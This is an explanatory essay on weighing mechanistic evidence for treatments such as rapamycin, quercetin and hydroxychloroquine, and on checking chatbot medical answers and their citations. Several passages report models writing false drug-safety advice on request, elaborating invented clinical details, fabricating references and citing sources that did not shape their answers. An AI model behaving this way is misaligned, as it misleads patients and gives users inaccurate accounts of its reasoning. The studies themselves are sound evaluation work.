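*The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes evidence *for* a mechanism from evidence *from* a mechanism. An experiment in which rapamycin inhibits mTOR in human cells is evidence for a mechanism, because it shows that one of the steps happens. Someone who concludes from those steps that the drug will help patients is using evidence from the mechanism, and that conclusion can be weak even if the experiment is excellent.

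One example is dalcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL cholesterol. HDL helps remove cholesterol from artery walls, and people with more of it tend to have less heart disease. In a trial of 15,871 people at high risk, dalcetrapib raised HDL as expected, but the people who took it were no less likely to have a heart attack or similar event. Researchers then searched the participants' genes and found that the drug seemed to help people with one version of a gene (39 per cent fewer events) and harm people with another (27 per cent more). This gave them a better mechanism, which they tested in a new trial of about 6,000 people with the favourable version. The reduction in events was much smaller this time and not statistically significant.

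### Two convincing mechanisms that trials overturned

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress extra beats by blocking the channels that let sodium into heart cells. Doctors therefore prescribed these drugs to prevent sudden death, until the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

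The researchers enrolled only patients whose extra heartbeats had already been suppressed by the drugs, so the first link in the mechanism held for everyone. They randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The death rates were 8.3 and 3.5 per cent, a difference of one extra death for about every 21 people treated. Deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a follow-up trial of a third drug also stopped early because of excess deaths.

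The mechanism failed at the link between fewer extra beats and fewer deaths, and the researchers couldn't explain why. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, warns that doctors have wrongly extended this result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

Beta-carotene looked even more promising because observational studies were consistent with the mechanism. It is an antioxidant, so it can neutralise reactive molecules that damage DNA, and the body also makes vitamin A from it. People who ate more fruit and vegetables containing it had less lung cancer. Three large trials then tested supplements against a placebo. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reports the Finnish ATBC trial. *Effects of a combination of beta carotene and vitamin A* (Omenn, Goodman and colleagues, 1996) reports the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial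 (CARET), and *Lack of effect of long-term supplementation with beta carotene* (1996) reports a trial in American doctors.

| Trial | Participants | Beta-carotene | Lung cancer, compared with no beta-carotene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBC | 29,133 male smokers, followed for 5 to 8 years | 20 mg a day | 18% higher (95% confidence interval 3 to 36%) |
| CARET | 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers, followed for 4 years on average | 30 mg a day, plus vitamin A | 28% higher (4 to 57%) |
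| American doctors | 22,071 men, 11% of them smokers, treated for 12 years | 50 mg every other day | 82 cases, against 88 on placebo |

Deaths from all causes were also 8 per cent higher with beta-carotene in ATBC and 17 per cent higher in CARET. The doctors were neither harmed nor helped. Later experiments in ferrets suggested that high doses can promote precancerous changes in lungs exposed to smoke, which may explain the difference. If so, the same compound sets off different processes in different people, and working out its mechanism in healthy cells would not have revealed the process that harmed smokers.

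### When a mechanism counts as evidence

The founders of evidence-based medicine, the movement that made randomised trials the standard for judging treatments, had cases like these in mind. They wanted doctors to rely less on reasoning about biological mechanisms and more on studies that compare treated and untreated patients. Their rankings of evidence usually put mechanistic reasoning near the bottom.

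The philosopher Miriam Solomon gives the strongest reason for this, which Auker‐Howlett and Wilde (2019) set out in *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*. Many treatments have made biological sense, and even worked in cells or animals, but then failed in people. Oestrogen improves blood fats, so doctors expected it to reduce deaths from heart disease, but it didn't. Solomon thinks we should expect such failures because an account of a mechanism seems complete but nearly always leaves something out, and some unknown process can cancel the effect. In her view, mechanisms are a good source of treatments to test but don't show that any of them work.

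Jeremy Howick, another philosopher, thinks this is right for most cases but allows exceptions. Turner (2017), in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee’s position*, lists his two conditions for reasoning from a mechanism to be strong:

1. There are no obvious gaps in what we know about the chain, all the way from the intervention to an outcome that matters to patients.
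2. The reasoning takes into account that mechanisms are complex and work only with some probability.

The antiarrhythmic drugs fail the first condition, since nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats keeps people alive.

A third position, proposed by Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, gives mechanisms a larger role. It holds that establishing a causal claim normally takes evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, and it has since become a theory called Evidential Pluralism. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) explains why both matter. A correlation may be due to chance, bias or confounding, and evidence of a mechanism makes these explanations less likely. One mechanism may also cancel the effect of another, and a correlation shows their net effect. A randomised trial can support both claims, because it makes confounding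 unlikely and so suggests that some mechanism exists, even if nobody knows which.

Auker‐Howlett and Wilde reply to Solomon in the same way. They accept that a mechanism can't establish a benefit on its own but argue that it can strengthen the evidence from a correlation, much as steel strengthens concrete. Their example is hepatitis C, which doctors used to treat with interferon. The drug leaves the body so quickly that patients on three injections a week had no useful amount in their blood for two days out of seven, while the virus multiplied fast. Attaching a polymer to interferon makes it last longer, so there was already good reason to expect the modified drug to work better when studies found that more patients cleared the virus on it.

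The reply succeeds against Solomon's claim that mechanisms provide no evidence at all. It gives less support to someone with a weak correlation and an attractive mechanism, because beta-carotene had both. Pluralists can fairly answer that neither was well established, since the correlation came from people's diets and nobody had traced the mechanism in smokers' lungs. But the same is true of most supplements that chatbots recommend. All three views imply that, for the man asking about rapamycin, a mechanism involving mTOR and autophagy can't make up for the missing trials.

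Mechanisms can also count against a treatment. Turner discusses homeopathy, whose makers repeatedly dilute a substance and claim that this makes it stronger. Critics argue that much of chemistry and physics would have to be wrong for this to work. Turner thinks that if the critics are right, this is strong evidence against homeopathy, and that a UK parliamentary committee was inconsistent to accept their argument and then give it no weight. The committee's reason was that some treatments worked before anyone understood them. Aspirin and lithium did, but not knowing how a treatment works is different from having good reason to think it can't work.

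Turner's other example is a joke study with a serious point. In 2000, a researcher randomly split the records of 3,393 patients treated for blood infections years earlier into two groups, then had someone pray for the patients in one group. Those patients had had shorter fevers and hospital stays than the others. Chance is a much more sensible explanation than prayer changing the past.

### Does looking at mechanisms let bias in?

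Critics of Evidential Pluralism worry that it makes weak drugs easier to approve. Howick argues that it suits drug companies, which want to win approval with a surrogate outcome and a plausible mechanism instead of a long trial. Others point out that a simple rule, such as requiring two positive trials, is harder to manipulate than a judgement about many kinds of evidence. Sung and Holman cite aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved largely on mechanistic evidence and that was later abandoned.

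Jones and colleagues begin their defence by pointing out that "mechanistic study" covers several designs of varying quality. A randomised trial can be one if it measures a step in the chain, and reviewers can check it for bias like any other trial. They also argue that reviewers who have to include all the relevant studies have less room to select the ones they prefer, and that agreement between different kinds of study means more because their biases tend to differ. Finally, they want a higher standard of proof, under which a benefit is established only if further research is unlikely to overturn it.

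Howick uses CAST to argue that trials are better evidence than mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses a different reading by Bennett Holman, who treats CAST as a case of massive bias from industry sponsorship and doesn't think it settles which kind of evidence is better.

The defence is persuasive for careful reviews, in which experts search for every study and follow a fixed procedure. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown, across many cases, that their method reaches more reliable conclusions than the usual one. The defence doesn't cover a chatbot's answer that names one mechanism and a few supporting studies, because such an answer has the flexibility that the critics object to without the full search that is supposed to limit it.

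### A procedure for checking the links

Anyone who wants to check a mechanism in an AI answer can work through these steps:

1. Write the mechanism as separate links, each a claim that could be false, and finish with an outcome that matters to the patient.
2. Find the evidence for each link, and note the species, the type of cell and the dose.
3. Compare the concentration that worked in the laboratory with the concentration people reach.
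4. Look for other pathways by which the intervention could cancel the benefit or do harm.
5. Derive a prediction that would turn out false if the mechanism were wrong, and find out whether anyone has tested it.

*The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* (Aronson, Auker‐Howlett and colleagues, 2020) describes good evidence for a link. Ideally, researchers should have shown the link in several relevant tissues and species. Strengthening or blocking it should change the outcome, whichever drug or genetic change they use. Larger doses should have larger effects, at concentrations that could occur in a living body.

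Attempts to treat COVID-19 with existing drugs show what happens when people skip a step. In early laboratory tests, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine stopped the virus from infecting kidney cells from African green monkeys. Maziarz and Stencel (2022), in *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19*, explain that the virus enters those cells with the help of an enzyme that needs acid, and hydroxychloroquine makes the cell less acidic. In human lung cells the virus uses a different enzyme, which works without acid, so the drug doesn't stop the virus from entering them.

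By the time researchers discovered this, many trials had already begun. In December 2020, 168 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine were active or planned. With the usual threshold of 5 per cent, about eight of them would produce a statistically significant result by chance even if the drug did nothing. A few early positive trials were therefore weak evidence that the drug worked, and larger ones found no benefit. Maziarz and Stencel argue that regulators could have avoided authorising the drug if they had examined the mechanism more closely. This is easier to see in hindsight, but anyone could have asked from the start whether the first tests used the right kind of cell.

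Earlier work on MERS, a related disease, provides examples for the third and fourth steps. Interferon alone blocked the MERS virus only at concentrations that doctors couldn't reach in patients. Adding a second drug, ribavirin, brought the required concentration within reach, and infected rhesus macaques showed signs of recovery on the combination. But macaques get only a mild form of MERS, without the severe lung damage seen in people, so the result was weak evidence that the combination would help the patients who most needed it. Mycophenolic acid worked even better in the laboratory, and some patients received it. It also suppresses the immune system, and researchers later found that infected marmosets given the drug died more often than those that weren't.

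### The chain from rapamycin to a longer life

The favourable summary compresses at least five links into a few words. Here they are with the main evidence for each:

| Link | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg a week puts enough rapamycin into the blood | Around 1 nanomolar or less inhibits mTOR in many cells, and commercial tablets produce higher blood levels than that | About 95% of the drug in blood is inside red blood cells |
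| The drug inhibits mTOR in the tissues that matter | Very strong in cells and animals, and good in transplant patients | Few measurements in healthy people on weekly doses |
| Inhibiting mTOR increases autophagy | Strong in yeast, worms and mice, with varying strength in human cells | Autophagy is hard to measure in a living person |
| More autophagy improves how the body works | Animal experiments | In people, the immune results conflict and come mostly from related drugs |
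| These improvements lead to a longer, healthier life | Mice live longer | No human trial has tested it |

The second link is among the best understood in biology. Rapamycin attaches to a small protein called FKBP12, and the pair then binds to mTOR and blocks part of its activity. A chatbot can describe this correctly, in detail and with good references, which makes the whole chain look stronger. But those references don't support the last two links, which are the ones the man cares about.

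The mouse evidence for the last link is impressive. In a 2009 study at three American laboratories, mice began eating rapamycin at 600 days old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. The age by which 90 per cent had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. But the mice ate the drug every day, in much larger amounts for their weight than people take, and lived in cages without the infections that people meet. Mouse results like these can justify a trial in people, but that trial is still needed.

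The word "periodic" in the summary is also a claim that someone could check. It implies that mTOR recovers between doses. The drug's half-life, the time in which the amount in the blood falls by half, is about 62 hours in transplant patients. After a week of 168 hours, the share left is

0.5<sup>168/62</sup> ≈ 0.15,

or 15 per cent of the peak. Whether that is low enough for mTOR to recover depends on the peak and on the tissue, so the half-life alone doesn't settle it.

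Recovery matters because rapamycin can affect both of the protein complexes that mTOR is part of. It quickly inhibits the first, the one people hope to target. In mice, long exposure also disrupts the second, and the animals then respond less well to insulin. People choose weekly doses partly in the hope of avoiding this. The favourable summary includes the hope that rapamycin "may even improve insulin sensitivity", but omits that the drug can also worsen it through the same protein.

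A marker of mTOR activity allows a prediction that could fail. When the first complex is active, it causes cells to attach phosphate to a protein called S6. If 5 mg a week works as the summary claims, S6 phosphorylation in the man's white blood cells should fall after each dose and recover before the next, but not on a placebo. A fall would support the second link but not the last three, and without one the explanation would fail at the second link.

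### Checking the concentration of quercetin

Fuellen and colleagues also asked their models about quercetin, a compound found in onions and apples and sold as a supplement. Some people take it to remove senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but don't die and may damage the tissue around them. Quercetin can kill some kinds of senescent cell in laboratory dishes, typically at concentrations of around 10 micromolar or more.

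Blood tests usually give results in nanograms per millilitre, so a reader has to convert them. A nanogram per millilitre is the same as a microgram per litre, and dividing by the compound's molar mass (302 grams per mole for quercetin) gives micromolar. Suppose someone has 15 nanograms per millilitre of unaltered quercetin in their blood, which is in the range that researchers have measured after 500 mg doses:

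15 / 302 ≈ 0.05 micromolar.

The laboratory concentration is 200 times higher. An explanation that cites the dish experiment as the reason to take a capsule does not account for this difference.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The gut and liver convert most quercetin into other forms, and the total including these may reach 1 or 2 micromolar. Some tissues may be able to convert these back into quercetin, and levels in the gut wall are higher than in blood. Anyone who relies on these points needs measurements of quercetin in the tissue concerned. Rapamycin passes this check more easily because it acts at such low concentrations, although the drug inside red blood cells isn't available to other tissues.

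### How much a chain of links should change one's mind

A chain is less certain than its links. Suppose an intervention depends on five links, and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is

0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33,

so the chain will probably fail even though each link will probably hold. This calculation assumes that the links are independent, that the benefit needs all five and that there is no other route to it. If the links tend to hold or fail together, the chance is higher. A second route would also raise it, and a counteracting pathway would lower the chance of a net benefit.

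In practice, the links are rarely equally likely to hold. If four links each have a 95 per cent chance of holding and a fifth has a 30 per cent chance, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance, and more evidence for the four strong links could raise that to 30 per cent at most. Jones and colleagues likewise treat a mechanism as only as well established as its weakest part. For rapamycin, another reference about how the drug binds to mTOR would barely raise the chance that the whole chain holds.

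A second calculation shows how much a reader should learn from hearing a plausible mechanism at all. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding the evidence if the intervention works, divided by the chance of finding it if the intervention doesn't. Suppose one in ten interventions of some kind works, so the odds before seeing any evidence are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a chatbot can produce a good biological story for 99 per cent of those that work and 90 per cent of those that don't. The ratio is then 1.1, and multiplying the odds by it raises the chance that an intervention works from 10 per cent to only 11 per cent.

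Suppose researchers run an experiment that gives a positive result for 50 per cent of interventions that work and 5 per cent of those that don't. The ratio of these rates is 10, so a positive result raises the chance that an intervention works from 10 to 53 per cent.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the intervention works, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A story that is almost as easy to tell for a useless intervention | 1.1 | 11% |
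| Certainty that some mechanism links the drug to the effect | 2 | 18% |
| An experiment that useless interventions rarely pass | 10 | 53% |

The middle row comes from *E-Synthesis* (De Pretis, Landes and Osimani, 2019), which presents a method for judging whether a drug causes a side effect. The method assumes that if the drug does cause it, a mechanism must exist, and that if it doesn't, there is still a 50 per cent chance of a mechanism that leads from the drug towards the effect without producing it. The ratio is therefore 1/0.5 = 2. The 50 per cent is illustrative and all the other figures here are invented too, but the order of the rows doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Even proof that a mechanism exists is modest evidence that the drug causes the effect, and a story about a mechanism is much weaker evidence.

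### Asking the system to explain the opposite

A reader can get a rough idea of the likelihood ratio by asking the chatbot to explain the opposite effect. The man could open two new conversations and ask in one why weekly rapamycin would strengthen his immune system and in the other why it would weaken it. In a single conversation, the first answer may bias the second toward agreeing with it.

Inhibiting mTOR may help ageing immune cells respond to a vaccine. It also stops immune cells from multiplying, which is why transplant patients take mTOR inhibitors. It's easy to write a fluent explanation of either effect. If both explanations start from mTOR, then mTOR doesn't help the man decide which effect to expect. He should look for what differs between them, such as the dose, the timing or a trial result. A good answer will also correct a question that assumes the wrong effect.

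Scientists can also reason from the same biological finding to opposite conclusions. Some blood pressure drugs may increase ACE-2, the protein that the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells. Early in the pandemic, one group of researchers reasoned that the drugs would make the disease worse by giving the virus more ways into cells. Another reasoned that they would make it milder, because ACE-2 protects the lungs. Aronson and colleagues noted in 2020 that both processes could be real. Trials later found that patients did about equally well whether they stopped the drugs or kept taking them.

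The test measures how flexible the story is. It can stop a reader from treating fluency as evidence, but it can't show whether the drug works. A skilled writer could also produce a fluent account of why smoking prevents lung cancer, even though smoking causes it.

Models have often been too willing to explain things that aren't true. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write notes advising people to switch from one drug to another for safety reasons, when the two were the brand-name and generic versions of the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with every request, although they could match the names correctly when asked. When told they could refuse and reminded to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected most of the requests.

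Omar and colleagues, also in 2025, gave six models 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or disease. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82 per cent of their answers, depending on the model and settings. A warning in the instructions lowered the average from 66 to 44 per cent. Newer models may well do better. A reader can test a current model by adding an invented enzyme to a question about rapamycin and checking whether the answer gives it a role.

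### Mechanisms from a knowledge graph

Some systems find mechanisms in a knowledge graph instead of writing them from memory. A knowledge graph is a database of items, such as drugs, genes and diseases, with labelled connections between them. A path through it can look very much like a mechanism:

rapamycin → inhibits → mTOR → regulates → autophagy → declines in → ageing.

TxGNN, published by a Harvard-led team in 2024, was an influential early example. It is a neural network trained on a medical knowledge graph, and it ranks nearly 8,000 drugs as possible treatments for about 17,000 diseases, many of which have no treatment. A second component removes the connections that the network doesn't need and shows the user the remaining paths, with a score for how much each connection contributed.

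The component selects the paths by their effect on the prediction, so they are more likely to be faithful than a chatbot's account of a mechanism, though they are still an approximation. Even a faithful path may not be justified, because the network may have relied heavily on a connection that is wrong or irrelevant to the patient.

One successor, K-Paths (2025), gives paths from a graph to a language model, which uses them to predict whether a drug treats a disease. Another, PROTON (2025), from the same Harvard laboratory as TxGNN, makes predictions about brain diseases, and its developers compared some of them with experiments on tissue grown from patients' cells and with health records. For someone judging a mechanism, such tests are more useful than a better-written explanation, because an experiment can show that a path is wrong. But the health records are observational, so healthy-user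 bias could explain some of their agreement with the predictions.

Fuellen and colleagues also recommend combining language models with knowledge graphs, and they describe what a detailed graph might add. Suppose an intervention changes the activity of genes involved in cell death, which looks like a sign of harm. A detailed enough graph might show that most of these genes specifically protect senescent cells, so the intervention could be removing cells the body is better off without. That would be a good reason to run an experiment, which would still have to show that healthy cells survive.

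A path leaves out most of the information needed to check a mechanism link by link. "Regulates" may mean increases or decreases, so a drug could be connected to a disease because it makes the disease worse. One connection may come from human trials and the next from a single experiment in yeast. The path usually doesn't include a dose, so quercetin can be connected to the death of senescent cells even if very little of it reaches the blood. It also doesn't show the size of the effect or whether other paths would cancel it.

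Paths are also common. In a graph of 100,000 items where each connects to 50 others, any starting point has 50<sup>3</sup> = 125,000 three-step routes, more than the number of items. Many of these routes end at the same item, so not every drug is three steps from every disease, but a system that searches for a path will often find one. A tester can check how often by asking the system for paths from the same disease to twenty drugs picked at random. If most of those drugs have a path as convincing as rapamycin's, the path is no reason to choose rapamycin.

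## Checking that the cited sources exist, agree and were used

Numbered citations follow nearly every claim in the favourable rapamycin summary. Someone who has the list of sources behind such numbers can check four things, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The source exists, and nobody has retracted it.
2. It supports the exact sentence it accompanies.
3. The answer doesn't leave out evidence on the other side.
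4. The source influenced the answer.

Anyone with a search engine can check in a minute or two whether a source exists. Finding out whether it influenced the answer requires running the model repeatedly and controlling which documents it receives. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that citations, as usually displayed, often show only whether the source exists, and not always reliably.

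### Does the source exist?

Language models can invent references with plausible authors and a real journal, especially when they write from memory. Some invented references have also reached published papers. In an audit published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues screened 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). An extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* adds that about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 458 in 2025. These are still rare, but a chatbot can copy a false reference from a genuine paper.

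The auditors called a reference fabricated if they couldn't find it in any database, and an error if it existed but had the wrong identifier. Readers should make the same distinction, because a mistyped number is a much smaller fault than an invented study. *Med-V1* (2026) automates the check for answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. It looks up each citation in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and counts a failed match as a fabrication. This is quick, but it can count a real guideline or book as fabricated because PubMed doesn't list it.

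To check a citation by hand, a reader can search for the exact title and compare the authors, journal and year, since a working link may lead to a different paper. The reader should also look for a retraction notice on the journal's page or in PubMed. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths in COVID-19 patients. Three of its four authors retracted it about two weeks later because they could no longer vouch for the data. The paper is still easy to find, and a model that learned about it before the retraction could cite it as sound.

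### Does the source support the sentence?

A model can also misreport a real trial. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, describe an answer about a 62-year-old man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The model correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin, but wrote that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38 per cent in its main trial. Those events fell by 14 per cent, while cardiovascular deaths fell by 38 per cent. A reader would notice the error only by comparing the sentence with the trial report.

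SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, makes this comparison automatically:

1. The model under test answers a medical question and provides links to its sources.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into separate medical statements.
3. Software downloads the text of the cited pages.
4. GPT-4o judges whether at least one cited page supports each statement.
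5. An answer counts as fully supported only if every statement in it passes.

Splitting the answer into separate statements matters because one citation often follows several claims. For example, "Iron tablets refill low stores and work best on an empty stomach" contains two statements, and the cited page may support only one. To validate GPT-4o as the judge, doctors assessed a sample of the same statements and sources. Its judgements matched theirs about 88 per cent of the time.

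*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises results showing that, across seven models, 50 to 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o with web search was among the best, but about 30 per cent of its individual statements lacked support. These models are now old, so the figures are a baseline and don't describe current systems.

The closest measurement for a current search product comes from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 the researchers searched Google with 3,611 health questions from HealthBench and collected the AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results. The overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could check about half of them against a cited page. An automated classifier found support for 47.1 per cent of these checkable statements. The classifier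 was stricter than people, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated that 56.7 per cent had support, with a 95 per cent interval of 45.3 to 68.6. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness, and those without citations scored about the same as the rest. This can happen because a cited page may itself be wrong, or a true statement may have a poor citation. Checking whether citations support their statements still matters, because a citation that doesn't support a statement gives the reader no reason to believe that statement.

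Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested a stricter arrangement. They built a small medical answer engine on four American guidelines about heart disease and diabetes, and told 14 models to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software checked that the quotation was genuine, and an automated judge decided whether it supported every detail of the claim. If it supported only part of the claim, another automated step searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence. The table gives the percentage of claims that passed at each stage:

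| Model | Genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |

Most failures were additions. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be counselled about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation didn't include the starting date. The last column suggests that the models mostly had the evidence and quoted too little of it. But a reader who sees only the quotation can't tell whether a detail was left out of it or invented. Telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their labels agreed well with the judge's (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81).

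These conditions were favourable because the researchers had GPT-4o mini generate the questions from sections of the guidelines, so the guidelines should have contained the answers. When a system searches the open web, the answer may not be there.

### Checking a claim against a knowledge graph

In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 20.8 per cent of all statements were factual claims with no citation, so there was no cited source to check them against. A checker can instead compare such claims with a medical knowledge graph. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) present one such method, FAITH, in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*.

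FAITH first has GPT-4o turn the answer into triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as

(dry cough, is a symptom of, bronchiectasis).

It then matches the subject and object to entries in the graph, allowing for synonyms and spelling, and finds the shortest path between them. If the path passes through one other item, the claim's score is

*W* = *S* / (e<sup>100*c*</sup>/*u*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*u*<sub>2</sub>).

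*S* measures how close in meaning the connections on the path are to the claimed relation. *c* is higher when the middle item has many other connections, and *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> measure how closely each connection is associated with the claimed relation. Suppose *S* is 0.8 and both *u* values are 1. A direct connection, which has no middle item, scores 0.8. A path through a very specific item, with *c* close to 0, scores 0.4. A path through a general item, with *c* = 0.01, scores only 0.22, because almost anything can be connected through a general item. The whole answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

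Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.70, better than the other automated measures. When clinicians gave an answer less than full marks for factuality, they also identified its most incorrect claim. FAITH found 59 per cent of these claims, and 65 per cent of the claims it picked out were ones the clinicians had identified.

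FAITH gave the marked claim one of its five lowest scores in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is less impressive if the answers were short, because five claims chosen at random from an answer with eight would include the marked one 62.5 per cent of the time. FAITH can help a reviewer decide which claims to check first, but a good score doesn't mean the answer is free of errors.

Like the paths that suggest mechanisms, a triplet usually leaves out the dose. It also leaves out the population, so "rapamycin improves immune function" becomes the same triplet whether the person is 50 or 80. Zhou, Huang and colleagues used a 2025 edition of their main graph, which can't include the 2026 New Zealand trial of rapamycin and exercise. A trial that finds no effect may never add a connection to the graph. FAITH also excludes claims whose terms it can't match, so an answer can score well even if its most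 unusual claim wasn't checked.

### When every citation is accurate but the selection misleads

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a herbal supplement would help her sleep. It recommends the supplement because "three randomised trials found that people fell asleep 11 to 14 minutes sooner", and it cites all three. The trials exist, nobody has retracted them, and the sentence reports them correctly. But researchers have run six trials of this invented supplement:

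| Trial | People | Time to fall asleep, compared with placebo | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 14 minutes sooner | Yes |
| B | 60 | 11 minutes sooner | Yes |
| C | 50 | 12 minutes sooner | Yes |
| D | 200 | 1 minute sooner | No |
| E | 350 | 1 minute later | No |
| F | 300 | No difference | No |

If we weight each trial by its number of participants, the average benefit in the three cited trials is

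(40 × 14 + 60 × 11 + 50 × 12) / 150 ≈ 12 minutes.

Across all six trials it is

(1,820 + 200 − 350 + 0) / 1,000 ≈ 1.7 minutes.

SourceCheckup compares each statement only with the pages the chatbot cited, so it would pass this answer, and the woman would have to notice for herself what is missing.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A search for "benefits of" a supplement tends to find papers that describe benefits, and the system passes only a few of them to the model. The pages it chooses can also differ from ordinary search results. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited only 44.4 per cent of the top five ordinary results for the same question, and relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline.

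The rapamycin answer could mislead in the same way. Its explanation could accurately cite the 2014 trial in which everolimus improved older people's response to a flu vaccine, but omit the much larger trial in which a related drug didn't reduce respiratory illness.

A reader can look for missing evidence in several ways:

- Search again with neutral words, then with "no effect" and "adverse events".
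- Look for a recent systematic review, in which researchers try to find every relevant study, and compare its list with the citations.
- Check whether the answer cites the largest trial.
- Search a trial registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, for trials that finished but never published results.
- Ask the chatbot in a new conversation for the best evidence against the advice, and check those sources too.

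If a search finds contrary studies, the GRADE questions about quality apply to them as much as to the favourable ones.

### A correct citation may not be a faithful one

A model can state from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct, but the page did not influence the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it.

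A correct citation may be enough for the man asking about rapamycin if he only wants to know whether a claim is true. Faithfulness matters more to a hospital that maintains a collection of guidelines for its chatbot, because the hospital expects the advice to change when it replaces an outdated guideline. A model that writes from memory may repeat the old advice and cite the new guideline for it.

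Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase from an answer, added it to a document that the model had not cited for it, and ran the question again. The model now cited the document for that phrase in 57 per cent of cases when the document was relevant, and in 12 per cent when it was random. The phrases averaged two to four tokens, so the model seemed to be matching words.

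The 57 per cent figure comes from one model, with planted text, in the condition that produced the highest rate. Other papers often repeat it more broadly than the experiment allows. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives it as the share of citations in current systems that can be post-rationalised, and Wallat and colleagues' own abstract is worded similarly.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller model and added a control with nothing planted. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead. Planting words from the answer in relevant but uncited documents caused a false citation for 9 to 15 per cent of claims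 on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages.

The control was useful in another condition, where the researchers planted words in documents that the model already cited for something else. The model cited these documents in 100 per cent of cases without the planted words, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. It cited them in 79 to 90 per cent of cases after the words were added, so that high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

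Research on the internals of these networks also suggests that citing a source is partly separate from producing the statement it supports. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) finds that the decision to cite depends on many components that detect a match between the document and the question. Such a match can lead a model to cite a document even if the statement came from memory.

### Removing the document and running the question again

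The practical way to test whether a source mattered is ablation, which means removing one item from the input and checking whether the recommendation changes. For a cited document, the steps are:

1. Save the documents that the system retrieved, and turn off further searching so that it can't find a replacement.
2. Run the question about 20 times with all the documents.
3. Remove the cited document and run the question the same number of times.
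4. Put it back, remove an uncited document of similar length, and run the question again.
5. Compare how often the recommendation appears.

The repeats are necessary because a model can give different answers to the same input. The uncited document shows how much the answers change when the input merely gets shorter. Suppose a tester does this for the sleep supplement and gets these results:

| Documents given to the model | Runs that recommend the supplement |
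|---|---|
| All | 18 of 20 |
| All except cited trial A | 9 of 20 |
| All except an uncited document | 17 of 20 |

*The Deterministic Horizon* measures a document's influence as the probability of a claim with the document minus the probability without it. For trial A, this is 90 − 45 = 45 percentage points. Removing the uncited document lowered the rate by 5 points, so about 40 points are due to trial A itself. With 20 runs for each condition, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that 40-point difference is roughly 13 to 67 points. The trial clearly mattered, but the tester would need more runs to determine how much.

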